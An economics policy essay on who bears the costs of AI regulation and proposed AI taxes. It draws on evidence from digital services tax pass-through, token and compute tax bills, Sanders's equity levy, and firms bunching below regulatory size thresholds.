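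Another study of Amazon, *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai 2021), finds that sellers bear a larger share of fees. It uses data on individual sellers and two fee increases that applied to only some products. Sellers passed about 45% of the fees charged to them on to consumers, and so bore more than half. When Amazon charged a fee to consumers instead, sellers still bore at least 64% of it.

The difference may come from how widely the fee increases applied. A national tax raised fees for every independent seller in the country at once, so shoppers had fewer ways to avoid the increase. Tsai's fee increases left out some products, so sellers who raised prices could lose customers to those products.

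The fees also reach businesses exempt from the tax. One seller, replying to Amazon's *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*, complained that he paid from his first sale on Amazon, though his own website would owe nothing until its sales reached £25 million. A revenue threshold in an AI law could similarly exempt a small company that trains models but leave one that buys access to a large developer's model paying higher prices.

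### Surcharges on the invoice

Several companies openly bill customers for digital services taxes. In November 2020 Google began adding 2% to the cost of advertisements shown in the UK and 5% to those shown in Austria, the same as the tax rates. In France it added 2% against a tax of 3%, to cover what it called "part of the cost". According to Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, the French surcharge will rise to the full 3% on 1 January 2027, and the Italian one will rise from 2.5% to 3%.

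Google's surcharges have also come down. It ended its India surcharge in September 2024, a month after India abolished a levy on foreign online sellers, and dropped its 2.5% Canadian fee when Canada repealed its tax. Shops, by contrast, have tended to keep the gains from cuts in value-added tax. Customers may find it easier to challenge a fee listed separately on an invoice once the tax has gone, although Google could still raise its basic rates without anyone connecting the increase to the dropped fee.

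Amazon raised its UK fees five months after the British tax began and did not backdate the increase. Since March 2026 it has based its surcharge on the tax rate in the country of sale, so a British seller pays 3% more in fees on goods sold through Amazon's French, Italian and Spanish stores.

In 2020, Apple instead reduced what app developers receive in the UK, France and Italy and left its App Store prices unchanged. It still adjusts developers' payments when these taxes change. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple updates App Store pricing and developer payouts across multiple markets* describes an adjustment after Turkey cut its tax from 7.5% to 5%, and 9to5Mac reports another in August 2026, after Tanzania raised its tax from 2% to 3%. The immediate cost falls on developers, who can decide whether to charge more.

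eBay absorbed the tax, telling its 300,000 British sellers in 2020 that it would not charge them new fees because of it. Facebook's owner, Meta, also paid the taxes itself until July 2026, when it began charging advertisers the local tax rate in six countries (Accounting Today, *Meta hikes fees for advertisers to cover Europe's digital taxes*). One of Meta's stated reasons was to "align with industry standards" (Tuoi Tre News, *Meta to charge advertisers a fee to offset Europe's digital taxes*). Google and Amazon had already been charging similar fees for years, so Meta had less reason to fear losing advertisers to them.

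A surcharge doesn't prove that the customer bears the cost. Google and Meta sell much of their advertising by auction, and bidders can lower their bids to offset the surcharge. An advertiser willing to spend €1.00 on a click will bid about 97 cents once Google adds 3%. If every advertiser does this, Google collects the same €1.00 as before and pays the tax out of it, even though the invoice shows the advertiser paying.

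### Do these taxes fall on monopoly profits?

Some economists argue that the companies' owners bear almost all of a digital services tax, because serving one more user costs a platform almost nothing. The Facebook example from EconoFact relies on this reasoning, and Hebous and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches the same result for platforms with negligible operating costs. On this view, a company would lose money by raising its price to recover the tax.

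Amazon's behaviour doesn't fit the zero-cost model, but Amazon isn't a fair test of it because storing and delivering each parcel costs money. Evidence from advertising is more relevant. *Global Spillovers of Taxation in the Online Advertising Market* (Lassmann, Liberini and colleagues, 2025) uses Facebook data to study taxes on company profits and finds that they feed into advertising prices, according to Langenmayr and Muddasani's summary. If so, the zero-cost model leaves out something important about how Facebook sets prices.

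Trade figures also suggest, though more weakly, that companies don't absorb the whole tax. Hebous and colleagues compared imports of digital services with imports of other services from 2005 to 2023, in countries that adopted a tax and countries that did not. Digital imports fell in relative terms after adoption. If foreign companies were absorbing the whole tax, their customers would have had no reason to buy less. Hebous and colleagues don't treat this as proof of who pays. The fall could also reflect companies starting to bill customers through local subsidiaries, which lowers recorded imports even if nobody buys less.

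Platforms serve both buyers and sellers, so they could also recover the tax from a different group of customers. Amazon, for example, could have kept its seller fees low and charged shoppers more for Prime, its subscription service. Langenmayr and Muddasani found only one change in Prime fees, which happened in August 2022 in all five countries, including Germany, which did not have the tax.

EconoFact warns that early price changes may be political. A company might raise prices visibly to turn voters against a tax, or hold them down to win goodwill. In a statement on its French fees, quoted by Tax Notes, Amazon predicted that small businesses would have to pass the tax on to consumers and said it had warned lawmakers. But Google is still raising its surcharges more than five years after introducing them, which suggests they are more than a protest, since they reduce sales.

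The monopoly-profits argument is therefore strongest for auctioned advertising and weakest for services that cost money to deliver. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so customers would probably bear a considerable share of a charge that grew with AI use. The developer would still lose some sales because of the higher price. Michel makes the same point about digital services taxes in *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus*.

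### Costs that stay inside the company

When customers don't pay, owners and staff share the cost. Economists have studied this split mainly through taxes on company profits. German towns set their own business tax rates, and Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch found that wages fell where the rates rose. Suárez Serrato and Zidar found that owners, workers and landowners all bore part of the burden of American state taxes. The owners' share was substantial, although the older textbook view was that investors escape a local tax by moving their money elsewhere.

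These findings apply only loosely to AI rules. A tax on profits makes each new investment less attractive, and a company that invests less usually needs fewer workers or pays them less. A fixed compliance cost doesn't change the return on the next data centre, so it gives a profitable developer less reason to hold down pay. If pay does suffer, the effect will probably be uneven, because a leading AI researcher can move to a company the rule doesn't cover, while a customer-support worker has less bargaining power.

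### When a rule covers only some developers

A charge that misses some competitors is harder to pass on. Suppose five developers sell interchangeable models with constant unit costs, each chooses how much to sell, and demand is a straight line. If a $1 charge applies to all five, the price rises by 5/6 of a dollar, or 83 cents. If it applies to only some of them, the rise is

price rise = number of covered firms / (number of all firms + 1) × charge

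If regulation adds a dollar per unit to the costs of two developers out of five, the price rises by 2/6 of a dollar, or 33 cents. Each covered developer then earns 67 cents less per unit and sells fewer units, while the three uncovered developers earn 33 cents more per unit and sell more. Customers pay the extra 33 cents whichever developer they buy from, so part of the increase goes to the owners of uncovered developers.

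For the largest developers, the most important rivals not covered by the laws may be open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. If several hosting companies offer the same open-weight model, competition between them keeps its price close to the cost of the computing power. Those hosts have no duties under New York's law, and the model's developer may fall below the compute or revenue thresholds in the state laws.

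Uncovered models hold prices down more when customers see them as good substitutes. A company that sorts customer emails can probably switch to a cheaper open-weight model if its supplier raises prices by 3%. A law firm that needs the most capable model available may have no alternative, especially if every developer at that level faces the same rule. The Amazon evidence is consistent with this. The tax did not cover ordinary shops or sellers' own websites, but Amazon still raised its fees in France, Spain and the UK, presumably because sellers could not reach the same shoppers elsewhere. It raised fees less in Italy, where its position was weaker.

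There is still little direct evidence on how firms pass on costs that their competitors don't face. *Who Bears the Brunt of Cost Shocks?*, a study of Amazon as both marketplace and shop, finds in early results that Amazon passes on less of a cost change than independent businesses do.

### Business contracts, subscriptions and free accounts

Businesses that buy AI by the token would probably see a price increase first. The developer can raise the price per token by a fraction of a percent, or add a surcharge for customers in one country, as Google does. A customer on a fixed-price contract would not pay more until renewal. Similarly, Amazon raised its Spanish fees six months after the tax began because that was when it published its next price list. Large customers can bargain for exemptions, and if they succeed, smaller ones may pay more.

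A developer that charges a round $20 a month for a subscription is unlikely to raise the price to $20.40, but it can reduce what the $20 buys. If a plan allows 1,000 long requests a month and the developer cuts that to 950, a subscriber who uses them all now pays 2.1 cents per request instead of 2 cents. Someone who makes 300 requests a month loses nothing. Lower usage limits therefore put the cost on heavy users, and a study that tracked only the monthly price would find no pass-through.

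A large enough cost could still push subscription prices up. In May 2026 Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered large streaming platforms to contribute 15% of their Canadian revenue to local programming. Within two weeks the government told the regulator to review the decision, partly because ministers feared higher subscription prices, according to KPMG's *Digitalized economy taxation developments summary*. Their concern doesn't establish that the platforms would have raised prices.

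A developer has no price to raise for free users, but it can give them a smaller model, slower answers, fewer requests or more advertising. It has a reason to do so if a rule adds a cost for each user, such as an age check or a human review of flagged conversations. Free accounts bring in little money directly, and developers offer them partly to win paying customers later, so even a small cost per account could lead developers to offer less. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, gives them no such reason, because cutting off free users would not reduce it.

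### What remains unmeasured for AI

No study has yet measured how much regulatory costs raise the price of AI models, or how many customers then switch from developers covered by the rules to ones that are not. Nor has anyone measured whether developers respond to rules by tightening usage limits or weakening free versions.

The AI laws now in force make such a study difficult. Langenmayr and Muddasani could isolate the tax's effect because Amazon sets different fees in each country and Germany had no such tax. If a developer sells the same model at the same price worldwide, researchers have no unaffected country to compare with. Token prices have also been falling quickly, so a rule might only slow the fall, which is harder to detect than a rise.

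The EU's high-risk rules may provide a better test because their grace period exempts hiring tools already on sale before 2 December 2027. Researchers could compare the prices of those tools with the prices of similar ones launched later. However, competition from the older tools might keep sellers of the newer ones from charging more, in which case those sellers' owners would bear the cost.

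## Who would pay a tax on AI tokens or computing power?

Several members of Congress introduced bills in 2026 to tax AI companies directly. Leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, as Ramzanali points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). A government can instead tax the computing power they buy, the tokens their models process, the revenue they earn or the shares their investors own.

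A tax on the computing power a developer uses for training would fall mainly on the developer's owners, as the cost of an audit does, though customers would get a worse product if the developer trained a smaller model in response. A tax on the computing power used to answer queries would fall partly on customers, because the developer would owe more tax as they used the product more.

Chip makers could also bear some of the burden. Suppose every country taxed chips, with a demand elasticity of 0.8 and a supply elasticity of only 0.2 because factories could not expand quickly. Under the competitive formula, buyers would bear 20 cents of each dollar of tax and chip makers 80 cents. If only one country taxed chips, the makers could sell elsewhere, and buyers in that country would bear nearly all of the tax.

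Taxes on tokens and on revenue grow with sales, like the digital services taxes that Amazon and Google have largely passed on. A revenue tax also covers services sold by the month or by the finished task. A levy on ownership takes part of the company, so it falls on whoever holds the shares when it applies.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax tokens or revenue, whichever brings in more. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 6 August 2026. It would cover certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The tax would fund grants to create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and infrastructure.

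Each company would owe either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens processed or 3% of its AI sales each year, whichever is larger. Certain dealings between affiliates would count as sales.

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they rise if it goes higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. One company's layoffs barely affect a national rate, so a company could not lower its tax by relabelling its job cuts. But the tax would also rise in a recession that AI did not cause, so AI could become more expensive when many customers had less to spend.

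Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of AI services in a year, all billed by the token at market prices, and its own staff use tokens worth $4 billion to write code and run experiments. Descriptions of the bill differ on whether those internal tokens would be taxed. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax on tokens that companies "sell", while PolicyRisk describes a tax on tokens "processed". The official long title of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) refers to "token usage", which could mean either. The table shows both possibilities, and a third case in which a separate company under the same ownership buys the $4 billion of tokens from the developer at the market price.

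| Case | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tokens do not count | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Internal tokens count | $100 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| An affiliate buys the tokens | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million |

At the starting rates, the token amount is larger than the revenue amount only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. Tokens sold at market price are worth exactly what customers pay, so a token base limited to those sales would never apply. The token base matters only if it also covers tokens that earn little or nothing, such as those a developer uses itself, gives to free users or sells below market price. For example, a $20 subscriber who uses $50 worth of tokens would generate $1.00 of tax on the token base and 60 cents on the revenue base. This suggests that the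 bill is meant to cover more than ordinary sales, though it doesn't settle whether internal use counts.

Casar has explained the revenue base as a safeguard. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he said that taxing the higher amount would keep companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. A tax on token value already prevents some of this avoidance, because a token twice as large should sell for about twice as much. The revenue base is more useful for services with no token price, such as contract review for a flat fee.

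Counting dealings with affiliates stops a developer from hiding sales inside its own corporate group, but it also gives the developer a reason to merge with its affiliate. In the example, merging would cut the tax from $150 million to $100 million if internal tokens count, or to $30 million if they don't, without changing anyone's use of AI. The Treasury could close this gap when it writes the detailed rules.

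Firms and the Treasury would also dispute how to value internal tokens. If the developer persuaded the Treasury to value its $4 billion of tokens at the $1 billion it spent on computing power to produce them, its tax in the second case would fall from $100 million to $40 million.

Who bears the tax depends on what the tokens are used for. In the subscription example from the first section, a 3% revenue tax raises the price by 31 cents when each subscriber costs the developer $20 a year, and by 93 cents when each costs $60. Subscribers bear about 17% of the tax in the first case and 38% in the second, so customers bear a larger share when a service uses more computing power. A tax on tokens used for research is a fixed cost, so the developer's owners would pay it first. If the developer then did less research, customers would get slower improvements.

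Casar's office also says the tax would help offset the tax break companies get when they automate a job. At the starting rates, it would offset only a small part of that break. If an employer replaces a worker paid $60,000 a year with a system that uses $10,000 of tokens, it saves $4,590 in payroll tax, at the employer's rate of 7.65%. Even if the developer passed on the full 3% tax, the employer would pay only $300 more for tokens.

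### Taxing use at the point of sale

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, a surcharge on inference (running a trained model to produce an answer). If the tax were 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the developer would owe the government 10 cents.

The country where the customer is located would collect the tax. A developer could move its servers to a low-tax country, but it would still owe tax on sales to customers in Greece or Argentina. Countries without AI developers would therefore receive revenue too. Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies with revenue below a threshold.

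This design makes relocation less useful, but the taxing country could face retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept their digital services taxes. If it imposed tariffs over a token tax, part of the burden would fall on exporters who have nothing to do with AI. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, because a group is harder to pressure than a single country.

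The proposal would also limit the tax to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This conflicts with one of its aims, which is to act as a kind of robot tax and stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. An employer that replaces its support staff with AI is a business customer, so it would pay nothing extra. Households using AI for themselves would pay the tax.

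Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has modelled how much of a token tax developers would pass on. They worry that higher prices would exclude people who can barely afford AI, and they recommend that economists simulate the effects before governments set a rate.

### Why tax the final user and not the inputs?

The exemption for businesses comes from Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, which relies on a 1971 result by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees that governments should tax final consumption and leave companies free to choose the cheapest production method. Suppose a bank can process a batch of loans with AI for $100 or by an older method for $105. A 10% tax on AI raises its cost to $110, so the bank uses the older method. The bank or its customers pay $5 more, and the government collects nothing.

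Taxes on business purchases can also build up along a supply chain. In a hypothetical chain, a developer sells model access to a hosting company, which resells it to a software company, which sells a finished product to the public. Each company owes 3% of its pre-tax price and passes on the full tax.

| Seller | Pays its supplier | Adds | Tax | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $100.00 | $3.00 | $103.00 |
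| Hosting company | $103.00 | $20.00 | $3.69 | $126.69 |
| Software company | $126.69 | $80.00 | $6.20 | $212.89 |

The government collects $12.89 on a product that would have cost $200 without the tax, but it would collect only $6 if it taxed just the final sale. A single company that did all three jobs would also owe $6, so the tax favours large integrated companies over chains of smaller ones. H.R. 10044 could have this effect because it covers both companies that develop models and companies that sell access to them. A value-added tax avoids this by letting each business reclaim the tax its suppliers charged.

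Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes on consumer chatbots but oppose taxes on computing power, which their paper *The future of tax policy* (2026) compares to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

Exempting businesses puts the tax on households, and the poorest households usually spend the largest share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood respond that the government can offset this through other taxes and benefits. Sellers would also have to distinguish businesses from households, which is difficult when a freelance translator and a student buy the same $20 subscription. Some consumers would avoid the tax by claiming to be businesses, leaving the others to bear it.

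Korinek and Lockwood's preference for taxing consumption has another basis. They prove that a constant tax on all consumption is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If t is the consumption tax rate, the equivalent rate on wages and wealth is

t / (1 + t)

A 25% consumption tax reduces what existing savings can buy by 0.25/1.25, or 20%, the same as a one-time 20% tax on those savings. Someone with $100,000 of savings can buy $80,000 of goods under either tax. Owners of existing wealth therefore bear part of a consumption tax, but the tax doesn't discourage new saving. A tax on AI services alone would burden existing wealth much less, because people could spend their money on other things.

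Korinek and Lockwood would accept compute taxes if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested their earnings, because human spending would then be too small a tax base to support governments. In their simplest model of that economy, the best tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% a year. In another excerpt on TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI will soon undermine the usual case against taxing capital. The economist Brian Albrecht replies that the usual case holds until robots have completely taken over.

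ITIF, a think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would raise costs for AI users in fields such as drug development and fraud detection, and that smaller companies would be the most likely to give up on AI. It also expects investment to move abroad. That argument is stronger for a tax on data centres than for a tax on sales to American customers, which a developer would owe wherever its servers were. ITIF doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

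Some supporters of a compute tax want it to discourage AI use. The economist Simon Johnson has called it a sensible option for slowing automation, in a remark quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the tax. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use cannot raise much money, because it leaves little to tax. Much of the burden then falls on people and businesses that would otherwise have used AI, even though they don't pay the tax.

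### Changing tokens, better models and private servers

A token has no fixed size. Developers use different tokenizers (software that splits text into tokens), and the same sentence can produce different counts in different models and languages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asking how anyone would identify a single token.

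The problem is worst for a fixed tax per token. At $1 per million tokens, a developer that doubled the size of its tokens would halve its tax without changing its service. The government would then have less money for the people it had planned to help. Users would also pay unequal amounts, since a message in a language that needs twice as many tokens would be taxed twice as much. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for each family of models and each language. H.R. 10044 instead taxes the value of tokens, which removes most of the gain from resizing them, but the tax would still be higher in languages that need more tokens.

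Developers could also evade the tax by underreporting tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that rent out servers to check the counts. If that failed, the government would charge an average rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. They concede that only inspection would work today. Cloud companies would probably pass the cost of checking on to developers through higher rents. Some developers own their data centres, so they would be checking their own counts. An average rate would overcharge people who ask short questions and undercharge those who set long tasks.

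More efficient models can also reduce the revenue from a tax on computing operations or tokens. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier base than operations. If a developer produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations collects half as much, while a fixed tax per token collects the same amount. But a new model may also complete the same job with fewer tokens. Suppose a task used to take a million tokens and cost $10, and a better model does it with 250,000 tokens for the same $10. A fixed tax per token would then collect three quarters less, while a 2% tax on value would still collect 20 cents.

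A tax on value raises less money when prices fall. If competition cut the price of that task to $2, the tax would drop to 4 cents, even if the AI replaced just as much human work. Customers would gain from the lower price, but the jobs programme would receive less money. Congress could raise the rate to make up the difference, but users who needed the most expensive models would then pay more.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on tokens or on access to outside models could push companies towards in-house AI, but add that few would build their own systems to avoid a low tax.

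Small customers would be more likely than large ones to pay a tax on tokens. A business that buys $1 million of tokens a year would pay at most $30,000 extra under a 3% tax, which would not cover the salary of one engineer to run its own servers. A business that buys $100 million of tokens would pay up to $3 million extra, enough to fund a team. Large customers could therefore switch to their own servers, or use the threat of switching to negotiate a lower price.

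H.R. 10044 tries to close this gap. According to Casar's office, a company that deploys an open-weight model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that sells access to such a model would be a covered seller under the definition in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). The tax would be harder to enforce against a company that ran the model privately, because it could say it used the model to improve its work, not to cut staff. Established employers with a record of job cuts would be most exposed. A new competitor that had used AI from the start, and so had no jobs to cut, might owe nothing.

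Taxing inputs such as data centres and electricity would reach some private users. Faivre and Cen suggest combining a token tax with a tax on data centres, although companies that buy AI from others could then pay both. Who pays would also depend on the size threshold. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, a separate House bill would tax electricity only at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity, so a company with a few racks of its own servers could be exempt. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would extend monitoring to every company that owns them.

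### Senator Sanders's levy on ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would take shares in AI companies instead of taxing their sales. Under U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each covered company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half of it. The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on 18 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

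Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 billion in total, and the levy requires it to issue another 100 to the Treasury. The company would still be worth $100 billion, but its original owners would hold only $50 billion of that. If staff held a tenth of the original shares, their stake would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. The burden falls on whoever owns the company when the levy applies, because anyone who buys shares afterwards pays a price that already reflects it. Share prices would probably start falling as soon as investors expected the bill to pass.

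Customers should see little immediate effect, because the levy leaves a company's most profitable price unchanged. The government's representatives on the board could change this over time, because the bill directs them to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when these conflict with the company's financial interests.

The public might wait years for its share of the money. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $2.5 billion on a $50 billion stake, but not if that required the fund to sell shares. The cash would have to come mainly from dividends, which unprofitable companies rarely pay.

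The bill also taxes shares that a company issues later, although Fortune's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the levy as a one-time tax. Suppose the same company raises $10 billion from new investors, bringing its value to $110 billion. The new investors would want shares worth $10 billion, and the Treasury would receive the same number of new shares, keeping its stake at half, or $55 billion. The earlier private owners would be left with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Raising $10 billion would therefore cost them $5 billion, which is a heavy charge on new investment.

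The same rule applies to shares that a company gives its staff, including those it promised before the levy. For every share it gave an employee, the company would have to give another to the Treasury, so it would have a reason to pay staff in cash instead. Paying in cash would be hardest for start-ups that cannot afford high salaries.

The levy covers companies with more than $200 million of yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that also runs other businesses would have to separate its AI business, and the levy would apply only to that part. Affiliates' receipts are counted together, so a company could not avoid the levy by splitting into subsidiaries. A company with $199 million of AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares, so the owners of a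 company near the threshold would lose far less by turning customers away than by crossing it.

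## Do the costs fall harder on small firms than on large ones?

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue and staff time than of a large firm's. *What Counts as an AI Startup?* is a discussion published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In it, the investor Guido Appenzeller describes start-ups of seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science, for whom writing an impact report is a major task. If one of the seven spends half the year on it, the company loses about 7% of its working time. A company with 7,000 staff could put 20 people on the same report all year and lose about 0.3%.

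Lawmakers usually respond by exempting firms below a certain size. This spares the smallest firms, but those about to outgrow the exemption face a sudden jump in costs. The jump is extreme under the Sanders levy, but firms also respond to much milder rules by staying small or appearing to. Economists have used that behaviour to estimate what the rules cost.

### What staying small reveals

The subscription seller from the first section makes a profit of $1.6 million a year from 40,000 subscribers paying $60 each. If a new rule applied only to sellers with more than 36,000 subscribers, the seller could escape it by raising its price to $64. It would lose 4,000 subscribers, but its annual profit would fall by only $16,000. It would do this if complying cost more than $16,000 a year.

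Economists who can't observe compliance costs can infer them from how much firms limit their size to avoid the rule. If the largest sellers that stay at 36,000 subscribers for this reason would otherwise have had 40,000, compliance must cost them about $16,000. It is hard to know how large those firms would have been, so researchers estimate it from the years before the rule began or from the pattern among firms far from the threshold.

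Firms may cluster just below an exemption threshold even when complying with the rule would cost them little. Near the most profitable price, this seller loses only 1% of its profit by cutting sales 10%, so it may limit its sales to avoid even a small compliance cost. The customers who stop buying and those who pay the extra $4 lose $152,000 in total, over nine times the seller's loss. Had the seller complied, it would have kept its price at $60, because the compliance cost is fixed. An exemption meant to protect small firms can therefore raise prices where the rule itself would not.

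### French firms at 50 employees

When French firms reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Far more firms reported 49 employees than 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

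Without such rules, the number of firms normally falls in a smooth curve as firm size increases. A purely fixed cost would create a pile of firms at 49 workers and a gap just above it. A cost that grows with the workforce would also make every larger firm smaller, shifting the whole upper part of the curve down. Garicano and colleagues found that shift, and estimated that the French duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Their result is therefore a better guide to AI rules whose cost grows with use, such as human review of automated decisions, than to the fixed cost of a safety framework.

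Garicano and colleagues estimate that workers lose most, because large firms hire fewer people and wages fall. Large firms also lose, while small firms gain because they hire at the lower wage without taking on the duties. If wages could adjust freely, small firms' labour costs would fall by 1.8% and the total loss would be 1.3% of GDP. Because French wages are slow to fall, unemployment increases and the loss rises to 3.4%.

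The size of that loss depends on whether firms really stayed small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) counted employees from payroll records instead of the numbers firms reported on their tax returns, and the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms reporting fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms risked little by misreporting, since an error on that part of the return carried no tax penalty. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the reported workforce passed 49.

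On this account, many firms grew normally and evaded the duties, so the economy lost less output than the earlier estimate suggests. Staff in those firms, however, went without the works council and profit-sharing they were legally owed. Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, citing the state's 2,190 inspectors. They also report similar cost estimates from payroll data, because the estimates depend mainly on the lower number of firms above the threshold, not on the cluster at 49 employees. The two groups agree that the tax returns show a spike but disagree about what it means, so the 3.4% is best read as a high estimate.

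### Banks and listed companies

The Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened US bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis, added duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) compares the number of banks on each side of these thresholds. Before the act, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. There was no such change around round numbers that triggered no rule, such as $20 billion.

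Alvero and colleagues calculate from this crowding that the largest bank to hold back at the $10 billion threshold would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets. Crossing the threshold therefore cost about 0.41% of yearly profits, or roughly $650,000 for a bank with $10 billion in assets and typical profits. Crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11% of profits. A bank with $50 billion in assets paid about $4.2 million a year in total, enough to hire 52 compliance officers.

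Survey estimates of the act's cost range from 1.8% to 9.9% of profits, but Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerated in the hope of lighter rules. Accounting comparisons, by contrast, understate the cost. When Alvero and colleagues compared the legal, audit and staff costs of banks above and below $10 billion, they found almost no difference, partly because banks that expected high costs had stayed below $10 billion. To check their own method, they repeated their estimate after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half.

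In Alvero and colleagues' simulation, the largest banks gained market share even though they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks limited their growth, and fewer small banks entered the market because future regulation made them less valuable. Borrowers paid slightly more, as the average lending rate rose by 0.046%. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, argues that banks near a threshold also merge to spread the fixed costs of compliance over more assets. Two $9 billion banks that merge come under the rules that start at $10 billion, but need only one compliance department.

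Listed companies can avoid a size rule without shrinking their operations. American securities rules depend partly on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that insiders and affiliates don't hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, using company filings from 1994 to 2018. They found that companies clustered below each threshold while its rule was in force, but not before or after. Companies stayed below mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares, and they left their operations unchanged.

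To convert the crowding into a dollar cost, Ewens and colleagues used earlier estimates of the cost of too much debt to a company. They estimated that the rules cost the median company 4.1% of its market value in total, and smaller companies proportionally more because much of the cost is fixed. A later version, summarised by Columbia Business School, gives 4.3% for the median company and 1.2% to 1.8% for companies near the thresholds.

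These costs only modestly affected how many companies were listed. Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing all of them would raise the yearly chance that a venture-backed company goes public from 0.95% to 1.4%, which would account for about 7% of the long decline in new listings. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports only modest crowding below the $75 million line from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. It also notes that the compliance cost cannot be estimated from crowding alone, because nobody observes what a company spends to keep its float down. Ewens and colleagues' dollar figures are therefore only as reliable as the cost-of-debt estimates behind them.

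### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to firms of every size and gives small ones only limited relief. It is more comparable to the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, which also cover small providers, than to the American state laws.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that many apps left Google's app store after the GDPR took effect and that far fewer new ones appeared. It estimates that users were considerably worse off as a result, before counting any benefit from better privacy. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will become popular, so a fall in launches also means losing some that would have succeeded. But some of the apps that disappeared may have depended on uses of personal data that the law was meant to stop.

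The law also shifted business towards the largest suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside companies that websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Websites dropped some of these vendors just after the law took effect, but they were more likely to keep the big ones, and Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

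Because websites made those choices, small vendors bore a cost separate from their own compliance bills. Website owners worried about legal risk had a reason to choose well-known vendors. AI developers exempt from the heavier state duties could face similar pressure. If hospitals and banks prefer to buy from companies with a published safety framework, an exempt developer may have to write one anyway or lose those customers.

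### The $500 million line

The heavier state duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it after industry objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

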